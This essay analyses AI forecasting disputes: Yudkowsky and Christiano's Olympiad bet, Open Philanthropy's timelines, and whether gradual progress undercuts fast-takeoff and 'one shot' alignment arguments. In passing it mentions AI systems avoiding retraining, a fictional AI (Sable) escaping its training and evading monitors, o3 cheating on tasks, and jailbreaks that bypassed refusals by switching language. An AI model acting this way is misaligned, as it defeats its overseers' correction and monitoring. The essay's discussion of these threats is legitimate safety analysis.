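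These results met the terms. The least certain condition was that the AI had to exist before the contest, which outsiders could not check. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet, Christiano had said he would grow more suspicious the longer a developer took to report a result, because it might have adjusted its model after seeing the problems. Both companies reported within a week. He had also worried that "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 Olympiad" were different deadlines, but a gold at the July contest satisfied both. The market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success, and a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that it had, "with Paul confirming". Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which in 2025 was problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering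 a grid with tiles.

### How much credit is one bit?

Yudkowsky had given the result a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so the Bayes factor is 2. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. Based on this bet alone, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky about two-thirds of the weight.

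Even that may be too much. When a commenter called doubling Yudkowsky's weight far too strong, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. Yudkowsky had also given the outcome a 16% chance. He won because he gave it a higher probability than Christiano did, and a commenter who posted 30% at the time did better than either of them.

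The failure on problem 6 slightly favours Christiano. He had put the chance that a gold-winning AI would solve all six problems at about 20%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past human level. Yudkowsky never confirmed that figure, but if it was right, the failure was 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 times as probable on Christiano's view, which cancels most of the factor of 2.

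Christiano had said beforehand that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because progress would seem to depend more on how hard engineers tried than on slow, smooth scaling. Those changes correspond to Bayes factors of 2 and 2.3. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problem, which is what happened.

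He also said a surprise gold would be weak evidence about smoothness in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no good trend to extrapolate. He added that a gold couldn't test his forecast that AI would have large economic effects before the end, because theorem proving earns little money.

Yudkowsky did not name the bet he claimed to have won. The Olympiad bet is the obvious candidate, because it was a formal bet with a peer that he had just won, and a commenter in the same discussion credited him with it. But its terms concern the date of one achievement and don't mention the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He might instead have used "bet" loosely to mean other people's prediction that AI would spend a long time in the human range, and offered the 7% as proof that they had lost. There is no way to tell which he meant. If he meant the Olympiad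 bet, his win supports his view by a factor of at most two, and only on how soon AI would master one kind of mathematics. If he meant the looser sense, nobody has stated the terms, so nobody can check who won.

### Open Philanthropy's thirty years

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited people with inside knowledge to correct him. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, especially its members in Oxford, had relied on bad forecasts before ChatGPT. His main examples were Cotra's median timeline of about thirty years and Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5% risk of catastrophe. He thought these beliefs determined where the funding went and displaced saner ones.

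He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had held real power over large grants or received Open Philanthropy's public backing. He did not count tolerance of dissent as such evidence. He compared Open Philanthropy's statements to those of a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to say the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

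His claim that Oxford as a whole expected AGI in thirty years or more fared worst. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, replied under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group. Eight people, not including Bostrom, each drew a curve of when they expected AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, seventeen years after the exercise. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", after a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. The eight private curves contradict the claim about Oxford as a whole, though they don't show who controlled any grants.

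Open Philanthropy's defenders largely accepted his account of its forecasts but disagreed with him about their effect. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose previous research centre Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed it was fair to say that around 2020 it held a median forecast of about thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin. He denied that this made much difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people who are unsure when AI will arrive tend to plan for early dates anyway, because they have more chance of changing the outcome if it comes early. Staff had also tried not to influence researchers. One frustrated Shah by refusing to tell him what Open Philanthropy believed on some question, so that its grantees would not adopt its opinions.

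Shlegeris made a similar argument from Open Philanthropy's publications. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI risk, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AGI within twenty years, and that he would otherwise have given the subject less priority. Shlegeris thought the organisation would have made very different grants if it had assumed that AGI was more than thirty years away and the risk was below 10%.

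In November 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By December 2025, he gave it more than 50% by about 2031. He granted that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he distinguished good forecasts from good decisions, since a trader can hedge well without knowing where a price will go. He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He also thought that some of the people with the shortest timelines had given worse advice, such as putting less money into policy.

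Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that researchers whose funder thinks disaster is distant and unlikely know what it wants to hear, and write papers that do more harm than good. He cited forecasters hired to study AI who, he said, had given a 1% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Another commenter looked up the forecasting tournament he seemed to have in mind and found that the superforecasters' 5th percentile for this was 2025, so they had given it at least 5%. That makes their forecast look less bad next to Yudkowsky's 16%, which is about three times 5% rather than 16 times 1%. The same superforecasters had been far more sceptical of AI than Open Philanthropy's staff, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please a funder. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give more weight to the simpler explanation that they were honestly wrong.

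### Was the method any use?

Shah called Cotra's approach the worst way to forecast AI "except all those other approaches that have been tried". He thought her date for transformative AI was too late, mainly because she left out the help AI would give to AI research before then. Davidson later added this. Shah thought the weakest part of Cotra's approach was the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by roughly the same factor in very different fields. The only support he knew of was an eight-page document. But he said even a shaky argument can justify a large change of mind in someone who starts with hardly any information.

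Kokotajlo had used the same model to reach a much earlier date. He changed each number he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet, and remembered getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that they began with an intuition and looked for numbers to match, if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

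The model was flexible enough to give very different dates. Cotra's estimates of the requirement in 2020 ranged from about 10^28 operations, based on what a human brain computes in a lifetime, to about 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. The gap is 43 doublings. At the earlier example's rate of 1.3 doublings a year, choosing the highest estimate instead of the lowest makes the date about 33 years later. Yudkowsky was right that the date depends mostly on which comparison a forecaster finds plausible, but the spreadsheet let Kokotajlo say exactly where he disagreed with Cotra.

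It is too early to say whether Yudkowsky or Cotra was closer. The commenter who had inferred a date of 2028 to 2030 from Yudkowsky's tweet and his bet with Caplan guessed that Cotra's 2050 implied about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. On these estimates, Yudkowsky does better if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra does better if it arrives later. The commenter put the chance that it arrives by 2037 at 55%.

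Barnett thought Cotra's forecast might still be about right. She defines transformative AI as AI that would raise the world economy's growth rate roughly tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett's own median date for its arrival was around 2045. A commenter called titotal made a simpler objection to Yudkowsky's post, that it was too early to call either side's dates bad because AGI had not arrived.

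## Can one view claim speed and concede gradualness?

Yudkowsky does not contradict himself when he says that AI came sooner than his critics expected and more gradually than he himself had expected, because gradual progress can start early. But the early arrival of capable language models supports a belief about when AI would arrive, while their steady improvement supports a separate belief about how gradual takeoff would be.

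Anyone who expected AGI well before 2050 had more reason than Cotra to expect something like ChatGPT in 2022. The theory that AI will leap in ability once it can improve itself gave no such reason, because the leap could come in 2030 or in 2130. Yudkowsky's advantage came from doubting that anyone could work out how much computation AGI needs from how much the brain uses. Someone could share that doubt and still expect steady improvement up to superintelligence.

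He might answer that both beliefs follow from his view that intelligence depends mostly on architecture and insight. That would explain why he distrusted estimates based on computing power and why he expected jumps. But AI came early largely because developers bought far more computing power than forecasters had expected. His doubt about Cotra's date may prove right, but his theory of intelligence suggested that AI would come early for a different reason.

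### Do language models count as steps towards AGI?

Someone who expects AGI sooner because of ChatGPT is treating language models as steps towards AGI that have covered some of the distance. If so, their progress is also the best sample anyone has of how AI approaches AGI, and that progress has been fairly smooth. Dismissing the smoothness as irrelevant to takeoff means treating language models as something other than steps towards AGI, in which case their early arrival is not much of a reason to expect AGI soon.

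Clara Collier describes a version of this problem in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She thinks that by far the most compelling argument for extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving. The book therefore has to mention today's models, but MIRI's story never included their predictable scaling. She concludes that the book uses facts about current AI when they help its thesis and relies on pure reasoning when they don't.

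A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by Max Harms of MIRI to the review, objected that the best argument is much older. Human brains show that intelligence is possible, machines lack some of the brain's limits, and people such as the mathematician I. J. Good could see decades ago where this might lead. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but it can't show that AGI is closer now, because it was just as strong decades ago.

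The problem affects Yudkowsky less than many who share his fears, because he has refused to give dates and guessed in 2022 that scaling ChatGPT would not produce AGI. But the less he relies on language models as evidence that AGI is near, the less he can claim their early success as support for his view. There are three main ways to avoid the problem, and each has a drawback.

### The threshold is still ahead

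One can accept that language models are steps towards AGI and still say that the leap begins only at some later level of ability, just as Fermi's reactor gave steady readings until the last few inches of rod came out. On this view, timelines shorten because the threshold is closer, and progress before it should be smooth. MIRI still argues for something like this, writing in *The Problem* that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence.

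This position is consistent, but its holder has to say where the threshold is. In 2008 Yudkowsky put the real explosion at the point where AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers. AI now appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, and so far the result is faster but still gradual progress. That doesn't refute him, because models are still poor at choosing what to research. As with revenue, though, how much the record counts against the theory depends on where its holder had put the threshold.

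The theory also has to give up part of the history it predicted. In the 2011 version, AI mattered little to the world until a small team built the system that leapt ahead in capability. An AI industry already earning over $100 billion a year before that leap would not fit this account.

The remaining claim is about how quickly AI gets from human level to superintelligence. MacAskill, whom a commenter quotes under Harms's reply, thinks AI might take months or years to get from automating AI research to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky entertained in 2013, and sees no good argument for a sharp break. A defender of a threshold who settles for two years still calls the change a "leap" but agrees with Christiano about how long the final stage takes.

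### Language models are the wrong kind of AI

One can also deny that language models are on the path to AGI, in which case how smoothly they improve is irrelevant to takeoff. Byrnes took this position when he rejected the revenue test. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. He also expects AI of this kind to need far less computing power.

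The early arrival of language models can still bring AGI closer if they help researchers find the right kind of AI, but only to the extent that they speed up that research. Suppose that in 2023 someone expected the missing discovery in 2050. To bring it forward to 2030, language models would have to make the research almost four times as fast from the first day, fitting 27 years of work into seven. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was about twice as fast, and that was for improving language models, the research they are best placed to speed up.

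Language models have also led developers to build enormous data centres, which a better algorithm could use. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* imagines that developers build a data centre with a million processors for language models, which then stall for a year or more. Within two to five years, somebody works out the algorithm of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and runs it on that hardware, and AI ability jumps. This is the 2008 argument about unused computing power, except that the spare capacity now comes from language model data centres. Another commenter replies that a new algorithm takes time to scale up to the available hardware. Even today's models are smaller than the latest machines could in principle support, and developers needed about two years to bring one form of reinforcement learning up to the scale of ordinary training.

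In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential have rarely had sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. No industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to improve either one, so they are weak evidence that everybody has missed a secret of intelligence.

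The larger problem with this view is that it did not predict the success of language models, so the speed of their progress can't count in its favor. Its supporters have to treat that success as a surprise, which Byrnes readily accepts. The view also makes good news about language models less relevant. The host of the podcast Doom Debates recorded *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, surprised him by how capable it had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. He wanted to know how this should change his estimate of the danger. If AGI will be a different kind of machine, neither the ability nor the friendliness should change it much.

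### The danger never depended on a leap

Yudkowsky mostly takes a third position, that superintelligence would be deadly however gradually it came. He and Soares write in their book that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". They mean that the method people use to give a superintelligence safe goals must work the first time they build one, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

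Collier calls fast takeoff "a key plank" of MIRI's earlier case and notes that the new book gives it two sentences. She argues that without it, the claim that people get only one shot fails. If AI improves continuously, whether slowly or fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one chance. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed because, without a sharp break, she saw no reason why studying today's AI must fail to prepare people for later AI.

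Harms answered that most of the book's argument would hold at any speed of AI progress. Developers grow AIs that they don't understand, the AIs acquire goals nobody chose, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI, Sable, that can't improve itself much until after it has won. Harms granted that going slowly would help, but he thought slow progress was only half of what Collier needed, because safety work done on earlier AIs must also still apply to later ones.

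He also thought she had misread Yudkowsky as calling present work irrelevant, when Yudkowsky's claim is that it will be insufficient. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid found so late that engineers have only one chance to deflect it, even though earlier space missions taught them a lot that would help. An AI too weak to take over might never think about doing so, because the thought would be useless to it, so developers might first encounter serious scheming in an AI strong enough to succeed.

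In her reply, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the case required an intelligence explosion, but she still believed that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the story, Sable's makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has found a way past its training. The tools its makers use to monitor it don't work on its new way of thinking.

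Another commenter defended the story as fairly continuous. Sable combines three technical advances, and the commenter thought one could describe the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in much the same way. The book also notes that AIs had considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Collier objected that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, then what developers learned from those models ought to help them contain it.

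The book responds that safeguards can stop working when an AI starts to think differently. Developers trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that developers had fixed other failures, such as the hostility of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Both kinds of case occur, and a third commenter added a mixed one. Companies knew before release that models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks, and the companies failed to fix this in time, though the problem later became less severe.

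### How many tries does gradual progress give?

Collier and Harms used "shot" to mean different things. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives a more exact definition. A first critical try comes at the first point when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He leaves open whether such a point has to exist.

In the discussion under Harms's reply, Barnett doubts that one view can claim speed and concede gradualness. He expects successive AI systems to take over more of the world's work and decisions, with no single system deciding everything. He compares this to genetically engineered people who become smarter as the technology improves. There would be no day when someone built "the superhuman", and the engineered people would gain power through ordinary jobs and politics. In his scenario, developers could release imperfect AIs, see what goes wrong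 and correct the next ones.

One reply was that people might lose the ability to change course long before any AI takes over. The stock market hadn't depended on AI investment five years earlier, but participants in the same discussion were already citing its dependence as a reason not to ban further development. This danger is real in Barnett's picture, but it differs from the danger of a fast takeoff because a slow loss of control leaves people time to act, even if they fail to use it.

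Collier reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over alone, partly because biology and manufacturing require slow experiments. What people and other AIs do while AIs are in that range affects how capable an AI must be to take over.

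But as long as some AI, or group of AIs, eventually could win, gradual progress only postpones the critical try. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a passage from the book's online supplement that divides history into Before and After. Developers must align an AI Before, when it cannot yet kill them, and the alignment must hold After, when it can. An AI that thinks it has only a 10% chance of winning might attack anyway if it expects stronger rivals to replace it. The failed attempt would be a valuable warning, but it would not show how an AI behaves when its chance is 95%.

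Yudkowsky made his fullest defence in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He complains that people keep hearing "one shot" as a claim about FOOM, or that earlier AIs teach nothing, and he gives examples of failures that involved neither. NASA's Mars Observer travelled towards Mars for eleven months, and its engineers had earlier missions, vacuum chambers and excellent physics to learn from. They lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour slowly leaked into a pipe. In 1940 German troops crossed the Ardennes one battalion after another, but the French could not rebuild their fortifications between the first battalion and the second.

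He also doubts that being able to correct a system later removes the problem. NASA could send new software to its Viking 1 lander by radio, until an update in 1982 overwrote the instructions for pointing the lander's antenna. He adds that tests on weak AIs may mislead, just as you can't learn whether somebody is safe to trust with a billion dollars by lending them ten.

These examples show that continuous progress doesn't guarantee a second chance, but not how often people fail at the first attempt. A commenter under the essay pointed out that war gives both sides one shot and one of them often wins, as Germany did in the Ardennes. Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that alignment must succeed on the first critical try and that nobody can learn about alignment from failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Yudkowsky now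 rejects the second as well, so they disagree about how much of the learning carries over.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI has 100 flaws that could turn it against people, and each flaw that remains when the AI becomes strong enough to win has a 10% chance of proving fatal. Each six-month round of testing and repair by developers removes half the remaining flaws.

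| Time before the critical try | Rounds of repair | Flaws left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 0 | 100 | Almost none |
| One year | 2 | 25 | 7% |
| Three years | 6 | 1.6 | 85% |

Every row has exactly one critical try, but the odds change with the time available. A smooth takeoff that lasts a year is therefore still very dangerous, and Collier was wrong to treat "relatively fast and continuous" progress as enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which would have no time for slow trial and error if change came that quickly. A commenter under *The Problem* asked whether a three-year window with AIs close to human level would change MIRI's conclusion. In this example, it would change the odds a great deal.

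But now suppose that ten of the flaws appear only in an AI strong enough to win. Then the chance of survival can't rise above 35%, however many rounds of repair the developers complete. Smoothness matters because an AI that closely resembles the one before it is less likely to have new flaws. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that continuity makes it more likely that developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. MacAskill hopes for such a chain, with people and slightly weaker AIs repeatedly checking slightly stronger ones. Shlegeris therefore wanted to know whether weaker models would lack the worrying behaviour, or whether researchers would find it there if they looked harder.

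Nobody has measured the share of flaws that stays hidden, and Yudkowsky's examples don't provide an estimate. The case for danger therefore still holds if progress is gradual, but claiming that disaster is nearly certain requires an extra argument that most of the important lessons won't carry over. In the discussion with Collier, Harms agreed that the book does not prove disaster certain, but he still thought it showed that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

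This defense does not support fast takeoff. If the danger is the same on either view, smooth progress does not change the danger but still counts against anyone who expected jumps. The change of emphasis is also not wholly new. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* discusses an earlier claim that arguments for existential risk had moved away from an ultra-fast explosion in a single "seed AI", and tries to settle it by distinguishing sudden takeoffs from merely fast ones.

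### An illustrative calculation

A rough way to credit each view is to ask how probable the outcome was under that view. The probabilities below are invented. Early arrival and smooth progress are assumed to be independent given each view, so their probabilities can be multiplied. "Early" means that broadly capable AI came sooner than most forecasters expected.

| View | Early arrival | Smooth progress | Both |
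|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Gradual, with late dates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Gradual, with early dates | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Early arrival favors fast takeoff over the gradual view with late dates by a factor of 2, but smoothness favors that gradual view by a factor of 1.8, so the two are nearly even. An argument between Yudkowsky and Cotra would end roughly there if it used only these two facts. Together, the facts favor the gradual view with early dates over fast takeoff by 3.6 to 1, and over the gradual view with late dates by 4 to 1. Someone who began by thinking all three equally likely would finish with about 65% on the gradual view with early dates.

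Few people who expected gradual progress also expected it early, but the group needs only a little credit for predicting early dates. If people who expected a gradual takeoff had put just 4% of their confidence on early dates, their average would match the 0.20 for fast takeoff.

A defender of fast takeoff may object to the 0.5, arguing that the theory covers only the leap, not the years before it. There are two ways to apply that objection.

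| What the fast-takeoff view counts | Factor against gradual, late | Factor against gradual, early |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival and smoothness | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| Early arrival only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

If the theory makes no predictions about the years before the leap, it also makes none about when language models would arrive. The bottom row then applies, and nothing that has happened so far counts for or against the theory. Someone who counts speed in the theory's favor but calls gradualness irrelevant gets the middle row, which still does worse than the gradual view with early dates.

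A theory with a late threshold could legitimately reach the middle row if it had predicted smooth progress beforehand as confidently as Christiano did. Its probability for smoothness would then be 0.9 and its product 0.36, twice the figure for the gradual view with late dates. But a probability of 0.9 is hard to reconcile with the large, unpredictable jumps Yudkowsky expected in 2021.

One could also now build a better version of fast takeoff, in which AI arrives early, improves smoothly and then leaps. This version scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as its best rival. But anyone who builds it after seeing the results should also count the other versions they could have built. Suppose there were four equally natural ones, with early or late dates and smooth or jumpy progress before the leap. Early versions give early arrival a probability of 0.8 and late ones 0.2, while smooth versions give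 smoothness 0.9 and jumpy ones 0.1. The four products are 0.72, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.25. When all four versions are counted, hindsight has raised fast takeoff's score only from 0.20 to 0.25.

This discount doesn't apply to someone who chose the successful version in advance, as Kokotajlo nearly did. His 2021 forecast had early dates and steady scaling, and that year he said in a comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano that he leaned towards fast takeoff. He can claim to have been right about speed without conceding gradualness, because he predicted both. The record up to 2026 can't be used to distinguish his view from a gradual one with early dates, since they differ only about what comes next.

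The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If Altman's argument about spare computing power is right, early arrival makes smoothness more likely on every view. Raising the fast-takeoff view's figure for smoothness from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise its product to 0.28, clearly above the product for the gradual view with late dates but well below the product for the gradual view with early dates.

### Early dates strain slow takeoff too

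In a 2021 comment, Kokotajlo applied the same test to Christiano's view. He argued that if human-level AGI arrives in 2030, the world economy should double over 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029, and should probably already be accelerating. He saw no sign of acceleration. Accepting slow takeoff is therefore a reason to doubt AGI by 2030, and vice versa.

By his account, Cotra and Christiano mostly responded to this conflict by doubting the early date, while he mostly doubted slow takeoff. He thought everyone should doubt both to some degree. He also recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

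The conflict has sharpened since then. If world output grew at its usual 3% in both 2025 and 2026, completing a full four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling would require the following growth.

| First year in which output doubles | Growth required beforehand |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |
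| 2035 | 19% a year from 2031 to 2034 |

In the 2025 argument over the village-idiot chart, one participant said that a takeoff already under way would be closer to fast, and made the same point about schedules like the one in *AI 2027*.

This affects the result of the illustrative calculation. The gradual view with early dates scored 0.72 because technical progress has been smooth. If it also includes Christiano's forecast about world output, it has to account for an economy that is still growing normally in 2026. Suppose the chance of such growth was 0.3 on this view and 0.95 on the other two. Multiplying each view's score by that chance gives 0.22 for the gradual view with early dates, 0.19 for fast takeoff and 0.17 for the gradual view with late dates, which is almost a three-way tie.

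Supporters of slow takeoff could drop their forecast about economic output and keep the one about steady technical progress. They would regain most of their lead over the fast-takeoff view, but they would give up the definition of slow takeoff that Christiano offered as his test. This revision resembles the claim that FOOM was never essential to the case for danger, and readers should give it similarly reduced weight if supporters make it only after the economy has failed to accelerate.

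They could also point out that the test concerns the first one-year doubling of output, which might come well after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029 but factories, power stations and robots take until 2034 to catch up, the economy could still double over 2030 to 2033 and pass the test. The slow part of the takeoff would then come after AGI, without the long period in which weaker AI transforms the world and people get used to it. Kokotajlo had a related objection to using output at all. He expected people to lose the ability to steer AI before growth accelerates, so even if the economy later passed Christiano's test, it would be too late to serve as a warning.
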